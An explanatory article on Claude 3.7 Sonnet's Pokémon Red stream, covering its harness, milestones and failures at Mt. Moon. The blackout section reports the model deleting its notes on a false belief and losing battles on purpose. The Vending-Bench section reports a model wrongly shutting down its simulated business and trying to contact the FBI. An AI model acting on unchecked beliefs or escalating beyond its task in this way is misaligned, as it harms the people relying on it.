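# Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Pokémon stream: Mt. Moon and other failures

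## The game, the model and the software that connected them

Claude Plays Pokémon is a live Twitch stream in which Anthropic's language model Claude plays the Game Boy game Pokémon Red (1996). David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build software on Claude, made it as a side project. Anthropic started the stream in February 2025 alongside a new version of the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the two public runs that February and March, the model won at most three of the game's eight badges and spent about three days each time getting past Mt. Moon, a small cave near the beginning.

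### Pokémon Red and Mt. Moon

The player sees a map of square tiles from above and steers a boy across it with the direction buttons. Numbered routes connect the towns. Wild creatures called Pokémon appear at random in tall grass and caves, and the player can catch them and use a team of up to six in battle. Each turn, the player picks a move from a menu and the opponent responds. A Pokémon faints when its health runs out, and Pokémon that win gain levels and get stronger. Eight towns have a gym whose leader gives the player a badge for winning, and the player needs all eight badges to finish the game.

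Losing is a minor setback in Pokémon. When the whole team has fainted, the player "blacks out" and returns to the last Pokémon Center used, a building where the team is healed for free. In *The blackout strategy* (2025), a viewer's account of the second public run, Justis Mills calls this a gentle "game over" that allows another try. The game also waits for input, which suits a model that takes many seconds to make each move. Hershey chose Pokémon partly because it doesn't penalize inaction, according to Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, a machine-made summary of the interview in Latent Space's *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon*.

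The early story follows a nearly fixed order. The player starts in a house in Pallet Town and soon gets a first Pokémon from Professor Oak. The route then goes north through Viridian Forest, a maze of trees, to Pewter City, where the gym leader Brock gives the first badge. Cerulean City, which has the second gym, is to the east. After that, the player sometimes has to talk to a particular person to progress. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, a player who never speaks to Bill, who lives outside Cerulean City, gets stuck.

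Mt. Moon stands between Pewter City and Cerulean City. According to Bulbapedia's *Mt. Moon*, travelers cannot climb over it and have to go through the caves. The caves have three floors, with 1F at ground level and B1F and B2F below it. Three ladders lead down from 1F, each to a separate part of B1F, and more ladders connect B1F with B2F. To get out, the player has to go down to B2F, cross it, and climb back up to a part of B1F that the player cannot reach directly from 1F. A player who takes the wrong ladder reaches a dead end and has to walk back. Wild Pokémon interrupt the player along the way, and Zubat, a bat, accounts for 79% of the encounters listed for Pokémon Red in Serebii's *Mt. Moon*.

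The roads on both sides of the Mt. Moon cave are called Route 4. Bulbapedia's *Kanto Route 4* describes a western part, with the cave entrance and a Pokémon Center, and an eastern part that runs one way downhill to Cerulean City. So "Route 4 leads to Cerulean City" is true, but it doesn't help a player on the western part, who must cross the cave first. A player who healed at that Center and then blacks out in the cave wakes up on the western part of Route 4.

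### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Hershey's aims

A language model takes in text and produces text, and Claude can also take in images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added an extended thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes this as the same model with more time and effort to reach an answer. Developers can limit how long the reasoning runs. Anthropic chose to show the reasoning in raw form, and viewers of the stream could read it next to the game.

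That text is the main evidence anyone outside Anthropic has about why the model walked where it did. Anthropic warned, however, that its own research suggested models very often decide based on factors their written reasoning does not mention. A paragraph on the stream about looking for an exit is therefore better evidence of what the model wrote before it acted than of what caused the action.

Hershey started the project in June 2024. He was working with customers who were building agents (programs in which a model carries out a long task by itself, step by step), and he wanted a place to build one himself. A colleague had already tried connecting Claude to Pokémon. In MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), an interview from the first days of the stream, Hershey recalls that the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got out of the house and wandered around, and that the upgraded October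 version got as far as a first Pokémon. He considered a public stream then, but thought it would have been over in about 12 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to beat gym leaders, and Anthropic included a chart of the different models' progress in its launch announcement.

Hershey also had a more serious purpose, which he described to Engadget in *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* (2025) as understanding how Claude handles work over a very long period. Most tests of language models consist of a prompt and a response that is either right or wrong. Few measure whether a model can take in new information over ten hours, revise its plan and make progress, partly because ten hours of work is hard to grade. Badges solve this problem because the model has either earned one or not.

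For that purpose he wanted a model that had not been trained on the game, and software that did as little of the playing as possible. He told Engadget that he could have programmed a route for Claude to follow, but that this would only have tested whether Claude could follow instructions, which everyone at the company already knew it could. He had tried published agent frameworks, including Voyager, but preferred to put together his own. With each new model, the change he made most often was to delete parts of the prompt, mostly reminders to avoid mistakes that earlier models had made.

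Claude had no practice at playing Pokémon, but the text it learned from contains a great deal about the game, and Engadget notes that it could name the gym leaders in order. This knowledge may not have helped. In the discussion under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, one commenter cites Hershey as saying that the model's own knowledge often did more harm than good, and that the prompt therefore includes an instruction to rely on its notes instead.

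### One action, step by step

The harness is the software between the model and the game. It runs Pokémon Red in an emulator, a program that imitates a Game Boy, and repeats one cycle thousands of times. Hershey's public starter code, *Claude Plays Pokemon*, is a minimal version of the project with a five-step cycle. It takes a screenshot, reads the state of the game from the emulator's memory, sends both to Claude, receives an explanation and commands, and carries out the commands. The streamed harness had more parts but used the same cycle, and each pass through it counts as one action.

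Each action starts with a prompt from the harness. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the prompt has to include everything the model needs: tool descriptions, standing instructions (the system prompt), the model's notes, and the recent history with its screenshots. According to Summify, the system prompt takes about 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, and the notes can take up to 8,000. Most of the rest is history, which is limited to 30 messages, and the total can reach about 100,000 tokens per turn. Extensive experiments at that size cost thousands of dollars.

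Anthropic did not publish the system prompt. A full text that circulates online as the prompt is Claude's guess at it. Summify mentions basic facts about the game, and Hershey has described a few of the instructions.

Next the model writes its reasoning, often a paragraph or more, and calls a tool. In a typical case reported by Engadget, the model met a wild Zubat on its way to the tile at (24,24), noted that its strategy was to flee from such battles and save its strength, and pressed a button. Some of the reasoning that viewers read on the stream in February and March was probably ordinary text, though they generally took it for extended thinking. In his talk *Claude plays Pokemon* (2025), given when he relaunched the stream with the Claude 4 models, Hershey presented extended thinking *between* tool calls as new. He said earlier models drew up their whole plan in the first message.

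The harness then carries out the call and returns a new screenshot and a short readout from the game's memory. When Hershey spoke to MLOps Community, about three days into the first public run, the counter stood at 16,884 actions, or roughly one every 15 seconds.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made only one tool call at a time. To talk to a character and then record where that character stood, it had to take two actions, each with its own full prompt. The next generation of models could do both at once.

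### The tools and the view of the screen

The model had three tools. The first pressed buttons: A, B, Start, Select and the four directions. One call could hold a sequence of presses, and the model got no picture until the sequence was over. Hershey had to explain this in the system prompt because the model would plan to press A many times and stop when a conversation ended, though it couldn't see when that happened. The extra presses usually started the conversation again. Hershey said in the talk that the model once accidentally overwrote one of its Pokémon's moves this way, which hurt its progress.

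The second tool, the navigator, exists because Claude was poor at judging where its character stood relative to its destination. Claude picks a place on the current screen, and the harness walks the character there if a path exists. The navigator works only within that screen, so Claude still has to find the way through a cave by choosing which corner or ladder to head for. Hershey instructed Claude to use the navigator for moving around the map but to press buttons directly in battles, which it handled well enough.

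The third tool edits the knowledge base, the notes that the model keeps for itself.

Hershey called the navigator the only simplification he really made, which slightly understates the help. The harness also drew an overlay on each screenshot, with coordinates and marks showing where the character could walk. Engadget reports that Hershey had Anthropic's coding agent write much of the program, including this overlay. The memory readout gave the character's location and the team's health, so misreading a screenshot did less harm and the model did not have to keep opening menus. These aids did work that a human player does by eye, but the model still had to decide what to do next, which was what Hershey wanted to test.

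The readout can show that the character is on Route 4, but not on which side of Mt. Moon, because the route has the same name on both sides. To tell them apart, the model would have to use the coordinates or its memory of how the character got there.

### Summaries, notes and the critic

Sixteen thousand screenshots do not fit into any context window, the amount of text and images a model can take in at one time. About every 30 actions, the harness therefore had the model summarize what it had just done, and play continued from that summary instead of the full record. Hershey compared the process to an accordion. At 15 seconds an action, this would happen every seven or eight minutes, which roughly fits a viewer's estimate of about ten minutes in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective.

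Repeated summarizing loses details, and a summary that tries to keep everything grows too long, so the knowledge base was for information that had to last longer. In the version Hershey described to MLOps Community, it was part of the prompt, and the model could freely add and rewrite sections. He said he did not know whether this was the best arrangement.

This setup relies heavily on the model's judgment. Once the screenshots are gone, the only record of earlier play is the summary and the notes, both written by the model. If the model correctly records a dead end, it can avoid the place later, but if it records the dead end as an exit, the harness includes that error in every prompt until the model corrects it.

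The critic, a second instance of Claude, was meant to catch such errors. It reviews the player's notes and actions and tells the player when something looks wrong. One commenter on LessWrong guessed that Hershey had prompted it specifically to break loops. Mills thought that this kind of error-checking sometimes removes a false belief and sometimes confirms it. That seems right, because the critic is the same model as the player and judges it largely by the player's own notes.

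### The new memory after the first public run

Hershey changed the model's memory between the two public runs, replacing its single store of notes with short-term and long-term text files that the model could edit, store and archive. According to Mills, the model tended to keep separate files for overall strategy, progress, current goals and the area it was exploring. When it first entered a Pokémon Center, it might open its file on that town and add the building's coordinates. It could also load and unload files, so the notes on Mt. Moon didn't have to take up room in the prompt once the character had reached Cerulean City.

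Files can hold more notes than a single capped store and keep them better organized, but they also give the model more decisions to get wrong. It now had to judge which files to load and when an area was finished, and it could delete whole files. If it wrongly decided that an area was finished, it could lose all its notes on the area while still in it.

Hershey kept adjusting the harness after this. According to a reply under *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), a retrospective on LessWrong, the harness changed fairly frequently over the life of the project. The model was the same in the February and March 2025 runs, so any difference between them is due to the changed software or to luck, and one run of each cannot clearly show which.

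## What the stream showed, from Mt. Moon to the third badge

### Three badges before the stream began

The chart in Anthropic's launch announcement of 24 February 2025 plots the milestones that several versions of Claude Sonnet reached, such as collecting an item or beating a gym leader, against the number of actions they took. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins, and the versions between it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got stuck very early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in about 35,000 actions. Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025) names the leaders it beat as Brock, Misty and Lt. Surge. Misty's gym is in Cerulean City, and Surge's is in Vermilion City, the next town to the south.

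Anthropic made that run in private and did not say how many attempts were behind the chart. It also called the model "super effective" at trying several strategies and questioning its earlier assumptions. That is more accurate as a comparison with older models than as a description of what viewers later saw. Hershey made a more modest claim to Engadget, saying that the new model would still make a guess and act on it for hours, but that earlier ones would have kept doing so forever.

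In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, posted in early March, Julian Bradshaw worked out how long 35,000 actions take. About 48 hours into the second public run, the counter on the stream stood at roughly 12,000 actions. That is about 250 an hour, so 35,000 actions take about 140 hours, or three and a half 40-hour working weeks.

Other readings of the counter give a slightly slower pace. Viewers on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, followed the stream closely to settle their bets. They counted "steps", but Manifold's *What milestones will the (on-screen) Step Count reach in ClaudePlaysPokemon?* describes a step counter that rises as Claude thinks, so a step in these runs is an action. A trader in Manifold's *What will happen during the first run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025) recorded step 26,883 on the evening of 2 March and estimated at least 5,000 steps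 a day. At exactly 5,000 a day, 35,000 actions would take 168 hours, so 140 hours is probably a little low, but not by enough to matter.

### The first public run

The model was slow from the start. It took about five hours to get through Viridian Forest, according to Dexerto, and later about 2,000 people watched it struggle with a wild Jigglypuff that kept putting its Pokémon to sleep. In Pewter City it had trouble leaving the area around the gym. GamesRadar's *An AI is trying to teach itself Pokemon Red* describes it repeating actions and getting stuck by a fence.

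The model then entered Mt. Moon. It had been there for at least a day when The Information, a technology news site, checked the stream during launch week. Hershey told the site that he didn't expect the model to finish the game. He was thinking of the Safari Zone, a later area that players have to cross in a limited number of steps and that the model never came close to reaching. He said Mt. Moon had already shown that the model wasn't strong at finding the best path.

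Claude left Mt. Moon after 78 hours. At 250 actions an hour, that is 19,500 actions, more than half of the run. It went on to Cerulean City, won its second badge and got stuck again.

Accounts of what happened next conflict, even within a single post. Bradshaw writes that this run "got all the way to Vermilion City", and a few paragraphs later that it failed because the model never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. Both can hardly be true, because Van der Velde's *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red* says the player beats Misty, visits Bill, and only then leaves Cerulean City for Vermilion City. A commenter under Bradshaw's post remembers the run ending with the model endlessly searching the southern wall of Cerulean City, its notes almost entirely false. Engadget also reports that a promising run ended because the model failed to talk to Bill. On Manifold, the bet on reaching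 Vermilion City by step 40,000 was still open as traders discussed a reset, though someone would surely have collected on it if the model had arrived.

The first public run almost certainly ended in Cerulean City with two badges. Bradshaw may have been thinking of the private run on Anthropic's chart, which did reach Vermilion City.

Humans decided to end the run. According to another commenter, the stream's administrator said "some runs just are cursed" and set up a poll on whether to reset the game. The reset came at 35,000 actions, in the first days of March.

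### The second public run

Sources number this run differently. Bradshaw counts an earlier test as the first run, so he calls this one Run #3, and Engadget also calls it the "third run". Manifold's traders count from the start of the stream and call it the second.

The model now had the new memory files. It reached Mt. Moon after about a day and spent another 68 or 69 hours there, according to a timer on the stream. The timer kept running while the model was outside the cave after blackouts, some of which were deliberate. The total therefore covers the whole Mt. Moon area, including the stretch of Route 4 in front of the entrance.

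The model left Mt. Moon for good at step 21,496 and spent the next 9,000 to 10,000 actions in and around Cerulean City. To go south, a player has to walk through a house and down a path on the right. Van der Velde reports that the model took dozens of hours to find this way out, then jumped off a ledge to talk to someone standing outside the gym. Ledges in Pokémon work in only one direction, so the jump put it back inside the city. It then wandered into a back garden on the west side, where the exit is behind the houses and hidden from view. At one point it stood beside that exit, thought for a few moments and walked west to the river.

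This happened around 10 March. The model had already got through the house, so it was past the point where the first public run ended.

Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025) lists this run's milestones up to Flash. The last two rows below come from Bradshaw's follow-up post of 19 April, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025).

| Second public run | Actions |
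|---|---|
| Reaches Pewter City | 5,000–5,500 |
| Leaves Mt. Moon | 21,496 |
| Reaches Vermilion City | 30,500–32,000 |
| Gets Cut | 55,000–60,000 |
| Beats Lt. Surge (third badge) | about 61,000 |
| Gets Flash | about 118,000 |
| No further milestone by 19 April | about 215,000 |

Players can teach a Pokémon the moves Cut and Flash and use them outside battle. Cut removes small trees, one of which blocks the way to Surge's gym. Flash lights up dark caves such as Rock Tunnel, the next one on the route. Manifold's list has Flash at around step 100,000, but that figure is marked as uncertain, so Bradshaw's number is better.

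Mt. Moon made the stream famous, but later delays were longer. Getting from Pewter City to the far side of Mt. Moon took about 16,000 actions, including the fight with Brock. After reaching Vermilion City, the model took at least 23,000 actions to get Cut, which is on a ship in the city's harbor. After getting Flash, it made about 97,000 actions over about 500 hours without reaching anything new. Manifold's traders counted the next model's arrival at Rock Tunnel as going further than any previous run, which means this model never entered it.

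These milestones probably all belong to one run. Engadget mentioned a "recent reset" on 9 April, but it was probably referring to the reset in early March. The action counter stood at about 215,000 on 19 April, and at 5,000 or 6,000 actions a day the model could have made at most 60,000 of those after the article. Counting back at 5,000 a day gives a start around 7 March, within a couple of days of when the second public run began.

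The run actually ended soon after 19 April. TechRadar's *I’m a massive Pokémon fan, and now I’m obsessed with AI models*, which cites Bradshaw's post of that date, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was back in Mt. Moon after a reset and that its best result was still the third badge. A little over 70 people were watching. The run after the reset was a third public attempt, which explains why Manifold calls the next model's run the fourth.

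### The comparison with human players

Bradshaw began his first post by saying that the model played worse than a six-year-old would. His main evidence was that HowLongToBeat, a site where players report how long games took them, lists 26 hours for the whole of Pokémon Red. The private run had taken about 140 hours to win three badges.

Several commenters objected to the 26-hour figure because people who report their times to such a site are mostly keen players, and all of them have finished the game. One commenter doubted that even half of those who have played a Pokémon game ever completed it. Bradshaw accepted part of this but thought keen players were a reasonable comparison anyway, because Claude doesn't give up and has read more about Pokémon than most fans. He also remembered finishing the game as a child in roughly that time. The commenter replied that the figure still leaves out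 everyone who tried hard and failed, along with anyone too embarrassed to report their time.

The commenter is right that 26 hours is not an average for people who start the game, but this matters less because the gap is so large. A player who took three times as long would finish the entire game in 78 hours, which is how long the first public run spent on Mt. Moon alone.

Hours also exaggerate the gap between the model and human players because the model writes out its reasoning before every action. It does this even when crossing a room, which a person soon learns to do without thinking. Comparing the number of decisions would be fairer, but nobody seems to have counted them for human players.

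The comparison with a six-year-old is harder to defend. A commenter recalled playing Pokémon Red at eight or nine and being unable to leave the first room, as Claude 3.0 Sonnet was. Players have to stand on the rug and press down to leave, but nothing on the screen suggests this. So many got stuck there that the designers made the rug stick out in the 2004 remake. Other players mistook the Viridian Forest exit for a wall, and one lost every Pokémon in Mt. Moon, assumed the game was over and deleted the save file. The Information's reporter also got stuck in Mt. Moon at age eight.

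The same commenter said that people mostly get past such obstacles by asking someone or looking up the answer, and that Claude could do neither. Bradshaw replied that a child tries new things and learns from mistakes, and would do much better than Claude given as much time. Someone who had played Pokémon games as a child without knowing any English made a similar point: after failing five times in much the same way, you start to suspect something is wrong and try something else. Another reader asked whether the lack of a search engine was really what kept Claude from getting out of Mt. Moon.

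The first critic eventually softened, saying there would have been little to complain about if the comparison had been to a nine-year-old instead of a six-year-old. That conclusion seems about right to me, although all the evidence in the exchange comes from childhood memories. One reader suggested streaming an actual six-year-old playing without help, which would have settled the matter.

Bradshaw's post also quotes a friend who claimed that random button presses had beaten the game and might even handle mazes better than Claude did. Readers objected that truly random play would take an absurd amount of time, partly because it can reach positions that are almost impossible to escape. Bradshaw added a correction saying that the completed attempts had involved some human direction. TechRadar later repeated the original claim without the correction.

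### How much a few runs can show

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's public record consists of two long runs and the start of a third. The model got stuck in Mt. Moon every time, so its trouble there was not due to chance. It could sometimes win a third badge, and did so once in private and once in public.

The record is much weaker evidence of how well the model plays on average. In a footnote to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Bradshaw writes that Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied wildly between attempts, depending on how it happened to wander. The second public run got through about ten hours faster than the first, which could easily be luck. He thought a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models.

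Anthropic could have shortened the year by running several games at once, but that would not have lowered the cost. *Research Notes*, an account of running the same model with different software, puts 50,000 steps at about $1,500, or three cents each. At that price, the 215,000 actions of the second public run would cost around $6,500, and ten runs of that length would cost $65,000, though none of them might finish the game. Hershey's own costs may have been quite different. Much later, *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* still gave time and cost as the reasons nobody had compared full playthroughs by all the models on the same harness.

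Conditions also changed during a run. In the first run, the streamer pushed an update for a bug in the screenshots. A trader on Manifold wondered whether the bug had caused the model to check entire walls for openings, but the model kept doing this after the update.

The badge counts also depend on when people chose to end each run. The first public run lasted 35,000 actions and the second lasted at least 215,000. At 35,000 actions, the second run was in Vermilion City, more than 20,000 actions away from getting the move Cut. If Anthropic had reset it then, neither run would have won a third badge.

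## Why it got stuck: sight, movement, memory and planning

Badge counts show where a run stopped. The evidence for why it stopped comes from Hershey's interviews and from viewers who followed the stream for days at a time and compared notes on forums. Hershey knew more about the software and the older models, while the viewers recorded many more specific mistakes. They agree that the model saw badly but disagree about how serious its other weaknesses were.

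### Sight

Hershey told MLOps Community that Claude still wasn't very good at seeing the screen. After interviewing him, Engadget listed poor vision among the main reasons Claude struggled, and added that all AI systems have trouble with pixel art. People can use their imagination to see a few colored squares as a door or a nurse.

Viewers reported several cases of the model misidentifying what was on the screen. In Cerulean City, it wrote in its notes that it was at the entrance to the Pokémon Center when it was in front of an ordinary house. It discovered the mistake a few actions later, when it tried to go in and nothing happened. It had already mistaken the bike shop for the Pokémon Center, and it often mistook its own character for someone else.

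*Research Notes*, an anonymous account of running the same model on Hershey's public starter code, reports worse visual mistakes. Claude confused people with the balls that hold Pokémon and called empty ground a building. In the first room of the game, it walked confidently to the bed or a plant, writing that the stairs were there, and typically needed another 50 to 70 actions to find the real ones by chance. When asked for a text map of Viridian Forest while standing in tall grass, it drew almost solid forest. Such mistakes occurred even with an overlay that marked impassable tiles in red.

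*Research Notes* also attributes the long standstill at the end of the second public run to vision. To go on, the model had to use Cut on one particular tree, which it couldn't tell apart from the others around it. It had managed to cut the tree at Lt. Surge's gym, which stands nearly alone. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same author describes the run as trapped in Mt. Moon again at that point, far from where it would need to recognize the tree.

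The model also saw nothing between screenshots. As Engadget explains, it couldn't watch its character walk or hear the bump when it hit an obstacle. Where a human player would notice a wall at once, Claude had to work it out afterwards from a still picture and the coordinates. The same gap made it hard to talk to people in the game, who can wander off before the player reaches them. Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes the model trying to talk to trainers it had already beaten, often failing, and not understanding why its button presses had no effect.

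### Movement

In Mt. Moon, Bradshaw watched the model inch along solid walls, looking for exits that couldn't be there. It also kept choosing a nearby dead end over the longer, correct route. The navigator helped little because it only covered the current screen.

*Research Notes* is harsher about the model's pathfinding than Hershey was when he spoke to The Information. It describes Claude and two competing models as hopeless at any navigation harder than walking in a straight line, and suggests that the navigator on the stream was hiding much of the problem.

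Claude got stuck at walls partly because of bad eyesight and poor pathfinding, but also because it didn't always act on what it had written down. A commenter under Bradshaw's post saw it record that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through the eastern barrier of an area, then try the barrier again every time it came into view.

### Memory

The first public run spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon. At about 250 actions an hour and one summary every 30 actions, the model would have written roughly 650 summaries in that time, though this estimate relies on two approximate figures. To retain anything it learned in the first hour, the model had to carry it through hundreds of rewritings or save it in the knowledge base.

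One of Bradshaw's commenters considered this the biggest obstacle to faster progress and compared it to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and relies on notes to himself. Another pointed out that every tangent in the model's reasoning fills its limited working space with junk, so an important fact stays available only if the model keeps repeating it.

*Research Notes* is less concerned with forgetting, which it considers mostly solved by summaries and notes. It argues that a subtler problem remains, which is that the model has no sense of how long anything took. A person who found the right ladder after a day of searching would write that down first, but Claude may not write it down at all, because nothing in the last few screenshots shows that the ladder was hard to find.

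Then there are the notes that were wrong. *Research Notes* lists several from the stream:

- In Cerulean City, the model marked the house it had to pass through as explored without visiting the back half. It failed to find the exit for days.
- At the harbor in Vermilion City, it read an instruction to walk "up the gangplank" and noted that it should press up near the ship. The way onto the ship is down.
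- On board, it decided that one passenger after another was the captain, and spent hours at a time trying to get them to hand over Cut.

The first two are small misreadings that a person would correct within minutes, but they stayed in the notes. Hershey's instruction to rely on the notes probably made this worse, since it led Claude to trust false notes as much as true ones.

### Planning

Bradshaw and a friend he quotes mostly blame poor "executive function", a psychology term for setting goals, ranking them and staying focused on them. The friend's main example was training. Claude could raise its Pokémon's levels or move forward when either was its current goal, but it was bad at doing both. It would fight briefly while the team was healthy, then stop as soon as the team was moderately hurt. When the team was too weak to get through a cave, Claude also wouldn't decide to gain some levels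 and leave.

It also abandoned important goals for trivial ones. Van der Velde notes that it jumped off the ledge back into Cerulean City to talk to someone it had almost certainly spoken to before.

The commenter who saw the note about the eastern barrier also noticed that the model strongly favored the places its notes mentioned most often. In Mt. Moon, it once reached a ladder it had rarely found, then promptly ran back to see whether the first ladder led anywhere, although it had already seen the first ladder hundreds of times. Someone exploring a maze should instead favor unfamiliar places. The likely cause is that the notes are in the prompt, and familiar places take up more of them.

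The commenter also thought Claude's lack of impatience hurt it. A child gets sick of running into a wall, but failing did little to discourage Claude from trying the same thing again. Near the end of the first public run, according to Bradshaw, Claude walked in circles, kept entering the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken, without trying anything new.

### The deliberate blackouts

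The best-documented failure happened in the second public run. The model's whole team fainted in Mt. Moon, and its character woke up at the Pokémon Center on the western part of Route 4, in front of the cave. The model concluded that it was on the far side of the cave.

Nothing on the screen supported this, but the model acted on it immediately. It recorded Mt. Moon as cleared and deleted its notes on the route through it. According to Justis Mills, who described the episode as it was happening, the critic then strongly reinforced the mistake and told the player it should be able to go straight to Cerulean City.

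The road is called Route 4 on both sides of the cave, so the readout didn't correct the error, and the model searched the rock face for a nonexistent path to Cerulean City. Eventually it wandered back into the cave. Its notes listed the cave as finished, so it concluded that it had gone backwards. To return quickly to the Pokémon Center, it lost battles on purpose. It wrote a strategy file for doing this, and Mills counted at least eight deliberate defeats in a row.

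Each defeat seemed to work because the character woke up at the Pokémon Center, as the model had planned, and its notes listed that building as beyond Mt. Moon. Every defeat led there, so the result could not show the model that its plan was wrong. One of Bradshaw's commenters added that the model also gave up this way when it had made substantial progress toward the real exit.

That commenter put the chance of the model questioning its belief at basically zero, and expected it to escape only by getting lost and stumbling on the exit. According to a later comment, however, the critic recognized that the player was in a loop, and the model decided to go through Mt. Moon after all. Bradshaw records a blackout at the 25-hour mark. If that blackout started the confusion, the model spent up to 44 of its 68 or 69 hours in the area holding the false belief and recovering from it.

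The critic first confirmed the mistake and later helped to end it, probably because the evidence had changed. Early on, it had little evidence except notes that listed the cave as cleared. After many identical defeats, it could detect the repetition even without the Pokémon Center's location.

The viewers, who called Claude's blackout strategy a delusion, described it better than Engadget, which presents it as one of the "more novel solutions" the model developed, a way to escape from Mt. Moon. Losing on purpose does get a player out of a cave quickly, and nobody had told Claude to do it. But it puts the player back at the entrance, and Claude needed to reach the exit. Engadget itself reports that Claude deleted its notes because it mistakenly believed it had crossed the cave. Its reasoning was sensible given that belief, but it never checked whether the belief was true.

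Claude repeatedly sacrificed its own team while trying to reach Cerulean City, which was what it was supposed to do. Mills rightly disagreed with people who found the sacrifices ominous and spoke of misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

*On getting unstuck*, a 2026 essay, gives another version, in which Claude thought that fainting might take it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center. Its list of Claude's stuck moments came from a later Claude model, so Mills's account from the time is more reliable. The essay's general conclusion, that the model wrote down wild guesses and then accepted them as fact, still fits.

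Claude escaped the loop but later got into another. *Research Notes* reports that by late April, the same run was back in Mt. Moon. More than 100 times, Claude had gotten stuck, used the move Dig to return to the start, and tried again.

### Which weakness mattered most

Bradshaw's friend argued that no memory system could rescue a model that randomly decides it has achieved its goal and deletes its files. The blackouts support his argument, because the model used its new control over its memory files to delete the ones it needed.

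Another commenter argued for separating vision, memory and executive function, and guessed that Claude's executive function might be no worse than a human's. On this view, the model planned reasonably with terrible information, and its visual memory in particular was worse than a six-year-old's. This could explain the first deliberate defeat, since a careful person with only those notes and a readout giving the location as Route 4 might well have tried it once. By the eighth time, the same person would have begun to doubt the notes. Claude had bad information, but it also failed to notice that acting on it wasn't working.

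Vision explains much less of this episode than of those involving the houses, the stairs and the trees. The text gave the correct location, but ambiguously, so the model could make the mistake without misreading a picture.

Mills blamed the combination of a limited model and a harness that preserves its errors. He compared the result to hill climbing, a search method that always takes the step that looks best from the current position, and so can get stuck on top of a small hill because every step away leads down. In his account, each action has some chance of producing a mistaken idea, and eventually one gets into the notes whose results are so ambiguous that the model never corrects it. He therefore expected additional software to hurt about as often as it helped, unless it practically played the game, and thought the remedy was a better model.

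Others thought a simpler remedy would work. One of Bradshaw's commenters had the impression that Claude's long-term planning was fairly decent when it started from a clean context, and suggested that a separate copy could read a short summary of recent steps, recognize a loop and tell the playing copy to try something else. A reader of Mills's essay similarly suggested showing the model its plan with almost no other context and asking whether the plan sounded good. The reader argued that the model would then reject most of its false beliefs, because it has enough knowledge of the game to do so.

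Someone offered to bet that the clean-context idea wouldn't work. Another objection was that software designed around one game's difficulties shows little about the model's intelligence. The proposer replied that Claude could probably work out for itself how to divide a task, and that it didn't matter much whether people called this intelligence or capability.

The critic's record partly supports both sides. It repeated the player's mistake, as Mills would expect, but it also broke the blackout loop. *Research Notes* likewise describes a critic that occasionally picked up a false claim and passed it on, though it helped more than it hurt. Whether a second copy helps seems to depend on what it gets to read. A fresh Claude asked whether Route 4 leads to Cerulean City would probably have said yes, which is true but would have made things worse. It would have had a much better chance of spotting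 the problem if it had been shown eight identical defeats and asked whether the plan was working.

Mills's forecast has held up fairly well so far. By the time a later Claude model finished the game in 2026, Hershey had removed the critic from the harness, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*. But he had also made other changes, and nobody knows how Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have done with that version.

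### The vending machine test

While the model was losing on purpose, viewers shared a paper that seemed to describe the same problem. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has language models run a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices, and directs a second program that stocks the machine and collects the cash. Each job is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them all for up to 2,000 messages with only the most recent 30,000 tokens of history in view and some storage for notes.

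The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the predecessor of the one on the stream, and each had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, while the one human who tried the task ended with $844 after five hours. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went wrong.

The runs usually went wrong when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the model assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. It tried to have the machine restocked and got an error, because the delivery came later in the day. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Claude decided that the system had failed and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson call such episodes "meltdown" loops and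 found that models rarely recovered from them, although one Gemini model did after hundreds of messages.

As at Mt. Moon, the model misjudged its situation and built an elaborate plan on the mistake, when a simple check would have corrected it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries in its notes and never looked them up. The vending machine has no pixel art or maze, so the loops can't depend on poor vision or bad navigation.

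The paper's evidence about memory is weaker. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the day it stopped selling, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.17 across nine models). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. In a separate test with a smaller model, more memory made the results worse. Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns. This counts against the idea that models fail because the text they have to read keeps growing, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, which only begins once the window is full and old messages drop out.

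### Hershey's comparison with earlier models

Despite these failures, Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "spends less time stuck on assumptions" than the models before it. Because he was comparing it only with those models, the claim could be true even though viewers had just watched two days of blackouts. The blackout loop did end, though with help from the critic. People outside Anthropic can't check the comparison properly because the earlier models played in private.

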